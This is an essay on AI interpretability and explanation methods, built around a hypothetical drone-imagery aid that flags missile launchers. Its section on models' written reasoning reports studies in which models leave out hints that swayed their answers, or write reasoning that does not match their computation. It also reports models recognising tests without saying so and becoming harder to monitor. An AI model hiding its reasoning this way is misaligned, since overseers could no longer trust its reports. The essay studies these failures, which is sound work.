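*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation "in reasonable time". Lipton expects people's ideas of a reasonable time to differ by a few orders of magnitude at most. A person working at one step a second would complete 3,600 steps in an hour, but the 50-layer network needs about a million times as many. Even a thousand hours would cover only about a thousandth of the calculation.

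This test concerns a model's size, not its type. Lipton denies that rule lists and decision trees, which sort cases through yes-or-no questions, are inherently interpretable, since a very long list or a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The toy passes the test, while ten thousand rules in plain English would fail it. This is a problem for Wood's distinction between systems with too many parts for a person to work through and systems, such as deep neural networks, that present "genuine barriers to understanding". The toy is also a neural network, although a shallow one, and presents no such barrier. If large networks do, the barrier must come from their size or from something that their parts lack.

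A thousand people working in parallel could get through the 50-layer network's calculation in about seven weeks, but each would see only a thousandth of it. They could also have a computer check it, as mathematicians did for the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) recounts a dispute over whether mathematicians have really surveyed that proof, given that a computer had to check more than a thousand cases.

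Checking the launcher aid's steps, however, would achieve little, because nobody doubts the arithmetic. With one standard set of parameters, the top answer from PyTorch's version of the 50-layer network is wrong for about 24% of test photographs, though its multiplications are presumably as correct for those photographs as for the others.

Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a computer simulation's calculations and has checked them all. She may still not grasp how the steps are connected, or be able to tell what would have happened if something had been different. Similarly, someone could confirm the 0.7, the 0.3 and the 0.25 in the toy example without realising that an object of the same length needs a heat above 0.75 to be flagged. An analyst would find that threshold much more useful than the three numbers.

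### Long calculations whose parts have meanings

Ordinary software can also run billions of steps. But when a soldier asks why this month's pay is lower, a clerk can answer briefly and correctly that a deployment allowance has ended, without either of them looking at the individual steps.

Yet the payroll program seems to count as opaque on a well-known definition. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thinks this is the normal condition of computer simulation, because no human can examine and justify every element of the computation.

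Beisbart objects that Humphreys never settles which elements are relevant. If they are large, such as the state of the simulated atmosphere at a certain hour, there are few enough for a scientist to know. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but probably not every one matters. The individual additions have no bearing on the soldier's question, which is about an allowance.

Beisbart's main example is a British climate model, HadCM3, which projected a global sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. No one could explain that figure by going through the computer's circuits or its calculations. But a scientist can explain it using the model's starting state of the atmosphere and ocean, its equations for how they change, and evidence that the program solves those equations properly. Beisbart adds that scientists may still understand the result poorly, because they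 would find it very hard to work out how the 0.44 would change if, say, the model treated clouds differently.

A large number of steps does not by itself prevent explanation. Payroll software and climate models also take many steps, but their intermediate parts have stated meanings, such as "allowance" or "ocean temperature". Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. An image network hardly qualifies even at the input, where each number is the brightness of one dot in one colour.

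Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes more exactly what is missing. Creel separates three kinds of knowledge about a program:

- Functional transparency is knowing which rule the program follows in turning inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that rule.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

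Creel observes that someone with a neural network's parameters and an input image could trace every unit's response and so predict the classification. It would still be unclear why the network succeeded or how much each unit contributed. The engineers know the procedure used to train the network but not the rule it learned, so they lack functional transparency.

It is useful for an investigator to know that one kind of transparency does not guarantee another. Creel gives the example of telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data. Nobody could find that fault by studying the program. If the launcher aid flagged a lorry because a bad radio link had garbled the image, good records of the run could reveal this even if the investigator did not know the learned rule.

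Human-written software does not always have clear meanings either. Climate models grow over decades, and programmers add patches that make the model work but have no theoretical justification. Creel, following earlier writers, calls these patches kludges. Creel also recounts how scientists compared two standard cosmology packages and found coding errors that nobody had noticed. The clarity of software is therefore a matter of degree, with payroll software and large neural networks far apart and much other software between them.

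### What training leaves behind

The toy confirms that training records no grounds. Suppose the cooler object, which scored −0.75, was labelled "launcher" in the training data. The training procedure raises the object's score slightly by changing each parameter in proportion to its influence on the score. If it changes only the final sum, 1.5 might become 1.53, −2 might become −1.95, and −0.2 might become −0.1. The score rises to about −0.62. The toy now contains slightly different numbers but no record that an example labelled "launcher" changed them, and the next example will change them again.

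Engineers cannot always say in advance where training will end. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs, Lipton notes that they can prove training will reach a single solution. He calls this algorithmic transparency and says deep learning lacks it. A buyer should be careful with the term, because *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. In that sense, the launcher aid would arguably become algorithmically transparent once the supplier handed over the parameters.

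But a missing record does not prove there is nothing to find. No one wrote "hot and short" into the toy example, but algebra still recovered it. Deep networks, as described by He and colleagues, combine low-, middle- and high-level features. If that is right, the middle layers of the launcher aid may respond to edges and then to something like wheels or tubes, even though nobody has labelled them.

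The same applies to the point that a model's learning is spread across many parameters. In the toy, the effect of heat depends on four parameters (2, −1, 1.5 and −2), none of which equals 5, but adding up the two routes gives 5. In a large network the number of routes multiplies with every layer, and many of them switch on and off from one image to the next, so nobody can do the sum by hand. Both premises are true of the launcher aid as the supplier delivers it. They show that its reasons are not written down anywhere, but they leave open how much researchers could work out with better methods.

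### What a short account must leave out

The last step of the argument has a mathematical version. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an AI system as a function that assigns an output to every possible input. Rao defines an explanation as a second function that approximates the first and is simple enough for people to interpret. The paper measures a function's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it.

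Rao proves that if an explanation is simpler than the system by more than a fixed margin, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the system, so the system would have a program shorter than its shortest one, which is impossible.

One possible explanation of the toy is the rule "flag anything with a heat above 0.75". This rule is exactly right for objects of length 0.5. But an object with heat 0.8 and length 0.9 scores −1.95, so the toy ignores it, while the rule would flag it.

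Rao's theorem guarantees at least one such disagreement but does not determine how many there are. If every vehicle in the area had a length of 0.5, the heat rule would never fail in practice, but with a mixture of vehicles it might fail every hour. For an aid that either flags an image or does not, the theorem guarantees only one wrong answer, perhaps for an image that no drone will ever take.

Rao also argues that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error all at once. This argument holds only if the error stops being negligible as models become more complex, which Rao asserts but the theorem does not prove.

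Rao also claims that any much simpler explanation of a randomly chosen function will be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But the counting in the proof works only for explanations up to about a fifth as long as the function, and a trained model is unlike a random function because it was trained to pick up regularities. Rao notes that an accurate explanation can be far shorter if data with a thousand measurements really vary in only about ten ways, or if the explanation covers only inputs close to a particular case.

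Two of Rao's assumptions are also questionable as descriptions of human understanding. The shortest program isn't always the easiest to follow. Almost anyone can use a telephone directory, but a compressed copy is unreadable even though it is shorter. People also learn from explanations that could never replace the system. An analyst can't use the warning that the launcher aid mistakes timber lorries for launchers to predict the aid's output for most images, but that warning may be the most useful thing the analyst knows. Rao has shown that a perfect and much simpler copy of a complex model is impossible, but NATO and the UK Ministry of Defence asked for "appropriate" understanding, not for such a copy.

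### People are opaque too

An analyst's brain is at least as hard to read as an image network. Lipton points out that people have none of the forms of transparency he describes, and that their explanations of their decisions are unlikely to reveal how their brains work. Even so, armed forces expect analysts to give reasons and hold them to those reasons.

Asking people for reasons works because others can check a reason without looking inside anyone's head. If an analyst reports a launcher because "the tube is too thick for a log", a colleague can look at the tube, ask what would have changed the analyst's mind, or compare the reason with last week's report on a similar vehicle. An analyst who keeps giving poor reasons can go back for training. People sometimes invent a reason afterwards, and these checks only partly protect against that.

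This is a strong objection to the view that responsible use requires literal transparency. But it doesn't make the launcher aid equal to the analyst, because the aid's flags come without reasons that a colleague could check or challenge. Engineers could use a separate method to generate a reason, but they would then need evidence that the reason matched what the model had computed. Colleagues have long experience of when to believe an analyst's reasons. Whether it is fair to demand more of machines than of people is also disputed, and the answer depends partly on what testing can show.

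### Models that people can read

Another response is to avoid large models where possible. The American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, people should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. Rudin disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, arguing that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features.

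That restriction on the data matters because the claim is most plausible for tables whose columns already mean something to people, such as age, income or hours since the last service. Lipton gives the example of FICO, an American credit-scoring company that trains its credit models with logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted factors. The factors include a person's debt ratio and number of late payments, and FICO gives interpretability as one reason for using the method.

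The claim does not carry over to raw images, sound or free text, where large neural networks still perform best in 2026. Nobody can tell from a single pixel whether a vehicle is a launcher, so a short formula over pixels would probably be inaccurate and meaningless. Rudin and others have built image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, so people can look at the parts being compared. But a large network still calculates how similar those parts are.

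Even models of a readable type have to stay small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its standard decision trees so that a person can work through them, and includes a method that searches for the smallest adequate tree. People can misread even a small model. Lipton notes that a linear model's weight for the link between vaccination and flu can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. Someone who saw only one version could draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

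People can still find mistakes in a readable model that a good test score would hide. In another of Lipton's examples, a model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment could have put them in danger. A doctor who saw a negative weight beside "asthma" would have reason to object before anyone used the model.

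Defence ministries have plenty of data in tables, including maintenance records, supply figures and job applications. A ministry could reasonably require a project team that wants to use an opaque model on such data to show how much more accurate it is than a readable one.

The launcher aid is harder, because it starts from images. Its makers could split the job, with one part measuring an object's heat and length and a readable formula deciding whether to flag it. A thermal camera could measure the heat, but measuring the length would require finding the outline of a vehicle under netting, probably with another image network that has millions of parameters. The split would still help the analyst, who could see when the aid had measured the netting along with the lorry and disregard the flag. But the aid would ignore any clue in the image other than heat and length, so it might miss launchers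 that a single large network would have found.

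## What explanation methods recover and what they miss

If the launcher aid remains one large network, anyone who wants a reason for a flag needs a separate method to produce one. The result is a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after the output and from outside the calculation. The main thing to check is its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computed. The toy network with nine parameters flagged an object with heat 0.8 and length 0.5. The object's length lowered the score, but an analyst who knows that launchers are long would readily believe that it had set off the flag.

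### DARPA's programme

The American military paid for much of the early work on such methods. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran an explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021, and Wood credits the agency's projects with much of the field's visibility. The programme aimed to produce models that were easier to explain but still accurate, and to enable people to understand, "appropriately trust" and manage AI systems. In one of its two test problems, which was close to the case here, an analyst searches a large collection of images and video, a system recommends items, and the analyst decides which to report.

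David Gunning, who had set up the programme, published a retrospective with three colleagues in 2021. They reported that there was no universal solution, because different users need different kinds of explanation. The programme left a public toolkit of software and papers. Many of the programme's experiments measured how explanations affected users, not whether the explanations were correct. An unfaithful explanation can do well in such an experiment if people find it convincing.

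### Dividing a score among features

Feature attribution gives each feature of the input a share of the credit for the output. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. In machine learning, the features take the place of the players. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

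Here *n* is the number of features, and *S* runs through every group of features that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the model's score when the features in *S* have their real values and the rest have stand-in values, called a baseline. The last bracket is the change in score when feature *i* joins *S*. The fraction weights these changes so that the total is their average over every order in which the features could join.

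The toy has only two features, so there are two orders, each with a weight of one half. The calculation needs four scores for each baseline:

| Heat | Length | Score with baseline (0, 0) | Score with baseline (0.6, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | −0.4 | 0.35 |
| Real (0.8) | Baseline | 1.6 | 1.15 |
| Baseline | Real (0.5) | −2.4 | −0.75 |
| Real (0.8) | Real (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

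With the baseline (0, 0), adding heat first raises the score by 2, from −0.4 to 1.6. Adding it after length raises the score by 2.65, from −2.4 to 0.25. Heat's Shapley value is the average of these, 2.325, and the same procedure gives −1.675 for length. With the baseline (0.6, 0.3), the values for the same network and object are 0.9 for heat and −1.0 for length, so heat becomes the smaller influence instead of the larger one.

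Both calculations are correct. The baseline (0, 0) compares the object with something that has no heat and no length, which no drone will film. The baseline (0.6, 0.3) might be the average vehicle in the area. That vehicle scores 0.35, so the toy would flag it too. The two Shapley values then add up to −0.1, so an analyst who asked why the toy had flagged the object would in effect learn why it had scored slightly lower than average.

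Zero is a common baseline, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that its meaning can be arbitrary. On a temperature scale, for example, zero might be the freezing point of water or the coldest thing in the picture. Engineers can also average the results over many baseline cases. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in the missing features: at random, to fit the features already present, or by following the causal structure of the data.

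Filling in missing values to fit the other features can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose engineers gave the toy model a third measurement, width, but multiplied it by zero so it never affected the score. Because long vehicles tend to be wide, width could still get some of the credit. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes a linear model in which an unused feature gets as much credit as one the model uses.

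Supporters of Shapley values often cite a proof that no other method has a certain set of desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this uniqueness proof is meaningless because people apply the values to models in several ways, with "very different results". They recommend Baseline Shapley, the version in the table, which has its own uniqueness proof but still requires someone to choose the baseline.

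They also compare it with Integrated Gradients, a method that moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the score's sensitivity to each feature on the way. For the toy and the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns about 3.13 to heat and about −2.48 to length. Both pairs add up to 0.65, the difference between the two scores, so their sums can't be used to tell which pair is better.

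### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People mostly want attributions to work out what would happen if something changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines how well attributions support such conclusions. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the attribution it would have had on its own. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values, have both properties.

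The theorem imagines a user who has to decide between two descriptions of a model near a given input, for instance that the score rises with heat or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the chance of keeping the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of switching to the second when that is true. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. Under the theorem's conditions, for any complete and linear method,

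specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the user can do no better than a coin toss across all the models that fit the two descriptions.

The first condition is that the feature can vary continuously around the input, with at least some of the baseline lying outside the neighbourhood in question. The second is that the family of possible models includes models that behave in any given way near the input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but purely linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly, do not.

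The proof uses two models, one whose score rises with heat near the object and one whose score falls. The attribution also depends on how a model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from the object. One can therefore change both models there, where the user isn't looking, until heat gets the same attribution in each, even though they still respond to heat in opposite ways near the object.

Even in the toy example, an attribution can mislead in this way. An object with heat 0.8 and length 0.3 scores 1.15. With the baseline (0.6, 0.3), its length gets an attribution of zero because it equals the baseline length. Yet if the object were twice as long, its score would be −0.3 and the flag would disappear. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival.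 That conclusion may be right, but the theorem implies that the Shapley values alone could not have established it.

A worst-case theorem may matter little if the worst cases are rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For one very simple family of curves, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong between a quarter and a half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images.

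The image result is weaker evidence about the launcher aid than it first seems, because each feature in those experiments was a single pixel. An analyst would never ask about one pixel, only about the vehicle or the ground, which may cover thousands. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the image experiments did not test such groups.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a cruder method that works, which is to change the input and rerun the model many times. For example, they consider testing whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels where a watermark appears on an X-ray. If the model's output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of cases in which it is sensitive to them, with no false alarms. A modern graphics processor could run a 50-layer image network that many times in minutes. However, the number of runs needed in the worst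 case rises exponentially with the number of features, so an engineer has to know which question to ask before starting.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours an image according to how strongly each part affects the output. The simplest kind calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. For the launcher aid, it would overlay colour on the picture, probably brightest somewhere on the vehicle, and the analyst could take it in at a glance.

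A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's label, but usually not why. In 2019 Rudin, the computer scientist who argues for readable models, published two heat maps for one photograph of a dog. They looked almost the same, though one showed the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Similarly, a map for the launcher aid might be brightest over the truck bed whether the label was "launcher" or "timber lorry". The analyst would know where to look, but not which features made the load count as a missile tube rather than a log.

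A heat map may also depend little on the model it is meant to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this in two ways. In one, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output end. Since this destroys what the network has learned, a map that depends on the network should change noticeably. In the other, they trained networks on images with random labels, so the networks could not learn any real relationship between the images and their labels.

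*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested fully passed. Many methods produced a sensible-looking map of a handwritten zero for a network that could recognise digits no better than chance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives an example in which the outline of a bird stayed visible through every stage of randomisation. The method used there multiplies each pixel's sensitivity by the pixel's own value, which puts the original picture back into the map. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to edge detection, which traces outlines in a picture without any model or training data. People find outlines convincing because they would have pointed to the same outlines themselves.

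Inspecting the maps more closely by eye does not solve the problem. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* recounts cases in which the maps from before and after randomisation looked very similar but differed on numerical measures.

These results concern methods from 2018, and developers have since applied the checks to newer ones. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the same layer-by-layer randomisation to an image classifier called HiT, and the classifier's maps look very different afterwards. That is a good sign, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls the check a necessary condition that even the simplest method should satisfy. A map that changes with the parameters depends on them, but it may still misrepresent that dependence. A ministry buying the launcher aid with heat maps could reasonably ask for the results of the randomisation check and refuse any method that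 fails it.

### What would have changed the output

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output, such as "the aid would not have flagged this vehicle if it had been cooler". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in 2017 for automated decisions about people. Someone refused a loan could learn what income would have been enough, without anyone having to examine the model's internal workings.

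The toy network's flag on the object with heat 0.8 and length 0.5 has many counterfactuals. The flag would disappear if the heat were 0.75, if the length were 0.55, or if the heat were 0.77 and the length 0.53. Infinitely many other changes would also remove it. Software usually chooses the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on how one compares a unit of heat with a unit of length, and the network doesn't determine that comparison.

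In 2020 Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan introduced a method that returns several varied counterfactuals instead of one. These take longer to read but give a fairer picture, because an analyst who sees only the statement about heat could easily conclude that length had nothing to do with the flag.

A borrower can try to earn more, but the analyst can't change a vehicle's length. For the analyst, counterfactuals are useful because they show how close a case was and which measurement to check. If netting covers both ends of the vehicle, the measured length could easily be wrong by 0.05, enough to remove the flag. The analyst then has a specific reason to look for an earlier picture of the same vehicle without its netting.

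Counterfactuals are also easy to verify. Anyone with access to the model can run it on the altered object and see whether the flag disappears. If it does, the counterfactual is faithful about that one change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly, which is much the same check done many times.

Finding a useful change is harder for images than for tables. The smallest change that removes a flag from a photograph may be a speckle across thousands of pixels, too faint for a human to see. Researchers have known about this weakness of neural networks since 2013. Telling the analyst about the speckle would be accurate but useless. Newer methods use image generators to keep the altered picture realistic, for example by showing the same lorry without a tube. But the generator may also change the lorry's shadow, and then nobody can tell from that picture alone which change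 removed the flag.

### Looking inside the model

Other researchers try to work out what the parts of a network do. Much of this work concerns language models, which defence ministries may also use, for instance to turn a day's flags into a written summary. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, the American company Anthropic. They trained a second, more readable model to imitate parts of the first. This second model had 30 million "features", each of which becomes active for something people can often name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. They then traced which features affected which others in producing an answer.

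The researchers found that the model used two parallel routes to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached that answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method is valid, but it was not the one the model had used.

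Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model learns to add and to explain addition separately. It learns to add by whatever internal method reduces error in training, and it learns to explain addition by imitating explanations that people have written, so its explanation need not match its method. An image model that came with a fluent written commentary could have the same problem.

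The tracing method has its own problems with faithfulness, because it describes a readable imitation of the model instead of the original. The researchers therefore tested their findings by intervening in the original model, which gives much stronger evidence than a diagram that looks right. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin, apparently by way of features for Texas. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

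Even so, the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases are the successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. That much time may be acceptable for investigating one mistaken report, but an analyst with hundreds of flags to check could not use the method.

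Newer methods produce explanations that are faster to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another model's internal numbers in words, and a third to rebuild the numbers from the description. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the words must have carried much of the information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed signs that Opus was treating some situations as tests, although it had not written this anywhere. But the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other means.

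Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The original averages over many positions in text, some very noisy. Their version sorts the model's internal states into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings. They ask readers to treat the result like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

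Researchers disagree about how readable networks are. The usual view is that a single unit often serves several unrelated functions, which is why Lindsey and colleagues needed an imitation with separate features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this view rests on misread evidence. Almost none of the units in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image network, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99 to 100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret. A smaller version had one unit for cars in general, and a larger one had units for particular kinds of car.

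Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes the research as controversial. If the hypothesis is right, engineers might find a unit for wheels and another for tubes in the launcher aid, which is also an image network, without first building an imitation of it. They would still have to work out how thousands of such units combine to produce one flag, but they would start from parts with meanings, which payroll software has and the network otherwise lacks.

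### What models write about their own reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which looks like a ready-made explanation for each output. To test this explanation, researchers add a cue to a question, such as a hint that one of the options is correct. They then take the cases where the cue changed the model's answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue.

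*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) did this with multiple-choice exam questions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model that was not trained to reason. Chua and Evans regard the improvement as promising. Anthropic researchers ran a similar test in 2025 and got 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (2026) then reported 74.8% for the same model and suggested that the increase may be due to more obvious cues, a looser definition of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model between the tests.

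The results range from 39% to 75% for what is nominally one model, so none of them can serve as its general rate of honesty. In all three tests, though, the model left out the cue in at least a quarter of the cases where it had mattered. A military equivalent might be a covering note which mentions that headquarters expects launchers in a certain valley. A language model that summarises imagery could lean towards "launcher" because of the note and then describe only the vehicle's shape. The commander would take the summary as independent support for what headquarters already believed.

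Anthropic examined Claude's internal computation and found cases where the model's written reasoning didn't match it. When given a hint about the answer to a hard calculation, Claude sometimes worked backwards and produced intermediate steps that led to the hinted answer. In other cases, it described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of inside the model. On an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, the written steps did match the internal ones. Written reasoning can therefore be faithful, but a reader can't tell from the text alone whether it is.

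These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be harder to check in this way. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their reasoning internally, what they write covers less of it, even if everything they write is true.

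Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of priorities on 3 December 2026. It had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into readable parts. The team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding its cause. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

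So two leading research teams no longer treat a full account of how a model works as their main goal, although Cammarata's work may revive it. A defence ministry should probably not approve an opaque system on the assumption that someone will be able to explain it in a few years.

### Catching a model that relies on the ground

An explanation that leaves out almost everything can still be useful if it is faithful on one important point. Suppose most of the launchers in the aid's training images stood on sandy heath during an exercise, while most of the lorries were on tarmac. Training could reduce the error just as well if the model learned to recognise sand instead of launchers. Test images from the same exercise would contain the same pattern, so the aid would score well on them.

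An engineer who looks through heat maps for a few hundred flags might notice that many are brightest on the ground beside the vehicle. For the reasons above, the maps alone don't prove that the aid relies on the terrain, but the engineer can test this by removing the launchers from the sandy pictures, filling the gaps with more sand and running the aid again. If it still flags the empty heath, it is relying on the terrain. Pasting lorries onto sand and onto tarmac would also be sensible, in case the aid is reacting to the edges of the pasted patch. As with whether a medical model relies on a watermark, repeated runs can settle the question without anyone following the calculation.

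If the aid passes, the engineer has ruled out one bad reason for its flags. The aid could still be relying on shadows, or on a quirk of the camera used in the exercise, and nobody will find out unless someone thinks to test for it.

If the model fails, its makers can collect pictures of launchers on other kinds of ground and retrain it. Until then, they can exclude sandy heath from the operational design domain, the conditions in which people may use the aid. Wood argues that explainability is mainly useful to the engineers who design a system or investigate its faults, and much less to the people who operate it. That fits this case fairly well, since the engineer needs the heat maps and the altered pictures, while the analyst needs only the warning that flags on sand are unreliable.

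## Whether testing can take the place of explanation

An analyst can act on the warning that flags on sand are unreliable without knowing anything about the network, because the warning rests on tests. The UK Ministry of Defence makes a more general case of the same kind. Having conceded that people may be unable to explain individual decisions, it argues that they can still measure how well a system performs. Set out in premises, the argument is:

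1. Responsible use of a system requires justified confidence that it works well enough for its task.
2. Good performance in tests can justify that confidence, even if nobody knows how the system reaches its outputs.
3. Tests can show how the system will perform in the conditions where people will use it.
4. Therefore people may responsibly use a system whose individual decisions nobody can explain, provided it has done well enough in tests.

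The UK Ministry of Defence does not define "well enough". It declines to provide a scale of dependability and leaves the owner of the risk to judge the evidence. Its detailed guidance may contain thresholds, but outsiders cannot check because that part of the directive is not currently public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*.

Civilian bodies have the same gap. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 UK and EU documents on assurance and found that they call for testing but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. The study also had a language model sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics. It compared the model's answers with human labels, between eight configurations, and between five identical runs. A system can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another, so whoever chooses the measure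 partly determines the result.

### Reliability as a reason for belief

The idea that good performance can justify confidence has a philosophical form called reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. People trust their eyesight on these grounds, mostly without knowing how a retina works.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version for medical AI called computational reliabilism. If a system that calculates chemotherapy doses has proved reliable, they argue, staff are justified in trusting its next dose although nobody can follow the calculation. They take over four kinds of evidence for reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

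- verification and validation, which compare results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

Before the launcher aid is first used in war, it could have all of this evidence except a record of wartime use, which is what a commander would most like to see.

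Durán and Jongsma are sceptical of explanation methods because a second algorithm used to explain the first may be just as opaque, so someone needs a reason to trust it too. This objection is fair for a heat map that nobody has checked. Under reliabilism, though, the second algorithm only has to be reliable, and engineers can test that by altering the picture and running the model again. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, also point out that Durán and Jongsma at one point call transparency necessary for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim that reliability does not require it.

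*The Allure of Simplicity* groups Durán and Jongsma with the American philosopher Alex London and says their position rests on a consistency argument, that doctors should judge machine learning by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and that how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and surrounding tissue in cancer patients because a theory implied that this would prevent recurrence, but trials eventually showed that the theory was false. When causes are this poorly understood, London would put careful testing ahead of explanation and use each system only for the particular tasks on which it has passed.

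The aspirin comparison helps show that people can use something responsibly without knowing how it works, but it is a weaker guide to how long a test result stays valid. Véliz and colleagues observe that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. Freezing the launcher aid removes that difference, but its surroundings can still change. In an example from Véliz and colleagues, an algorithm correctly learns that patients from one postal district tend to have more serious cancers, because of a toxic factory there. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep sending people from that district for unnecessary surgery. Antibiotics are perhaps a closer comparison, since bacteria evolve resistance to drugs that worked well in trials, and an enemy can adapt deliberately and much faster.

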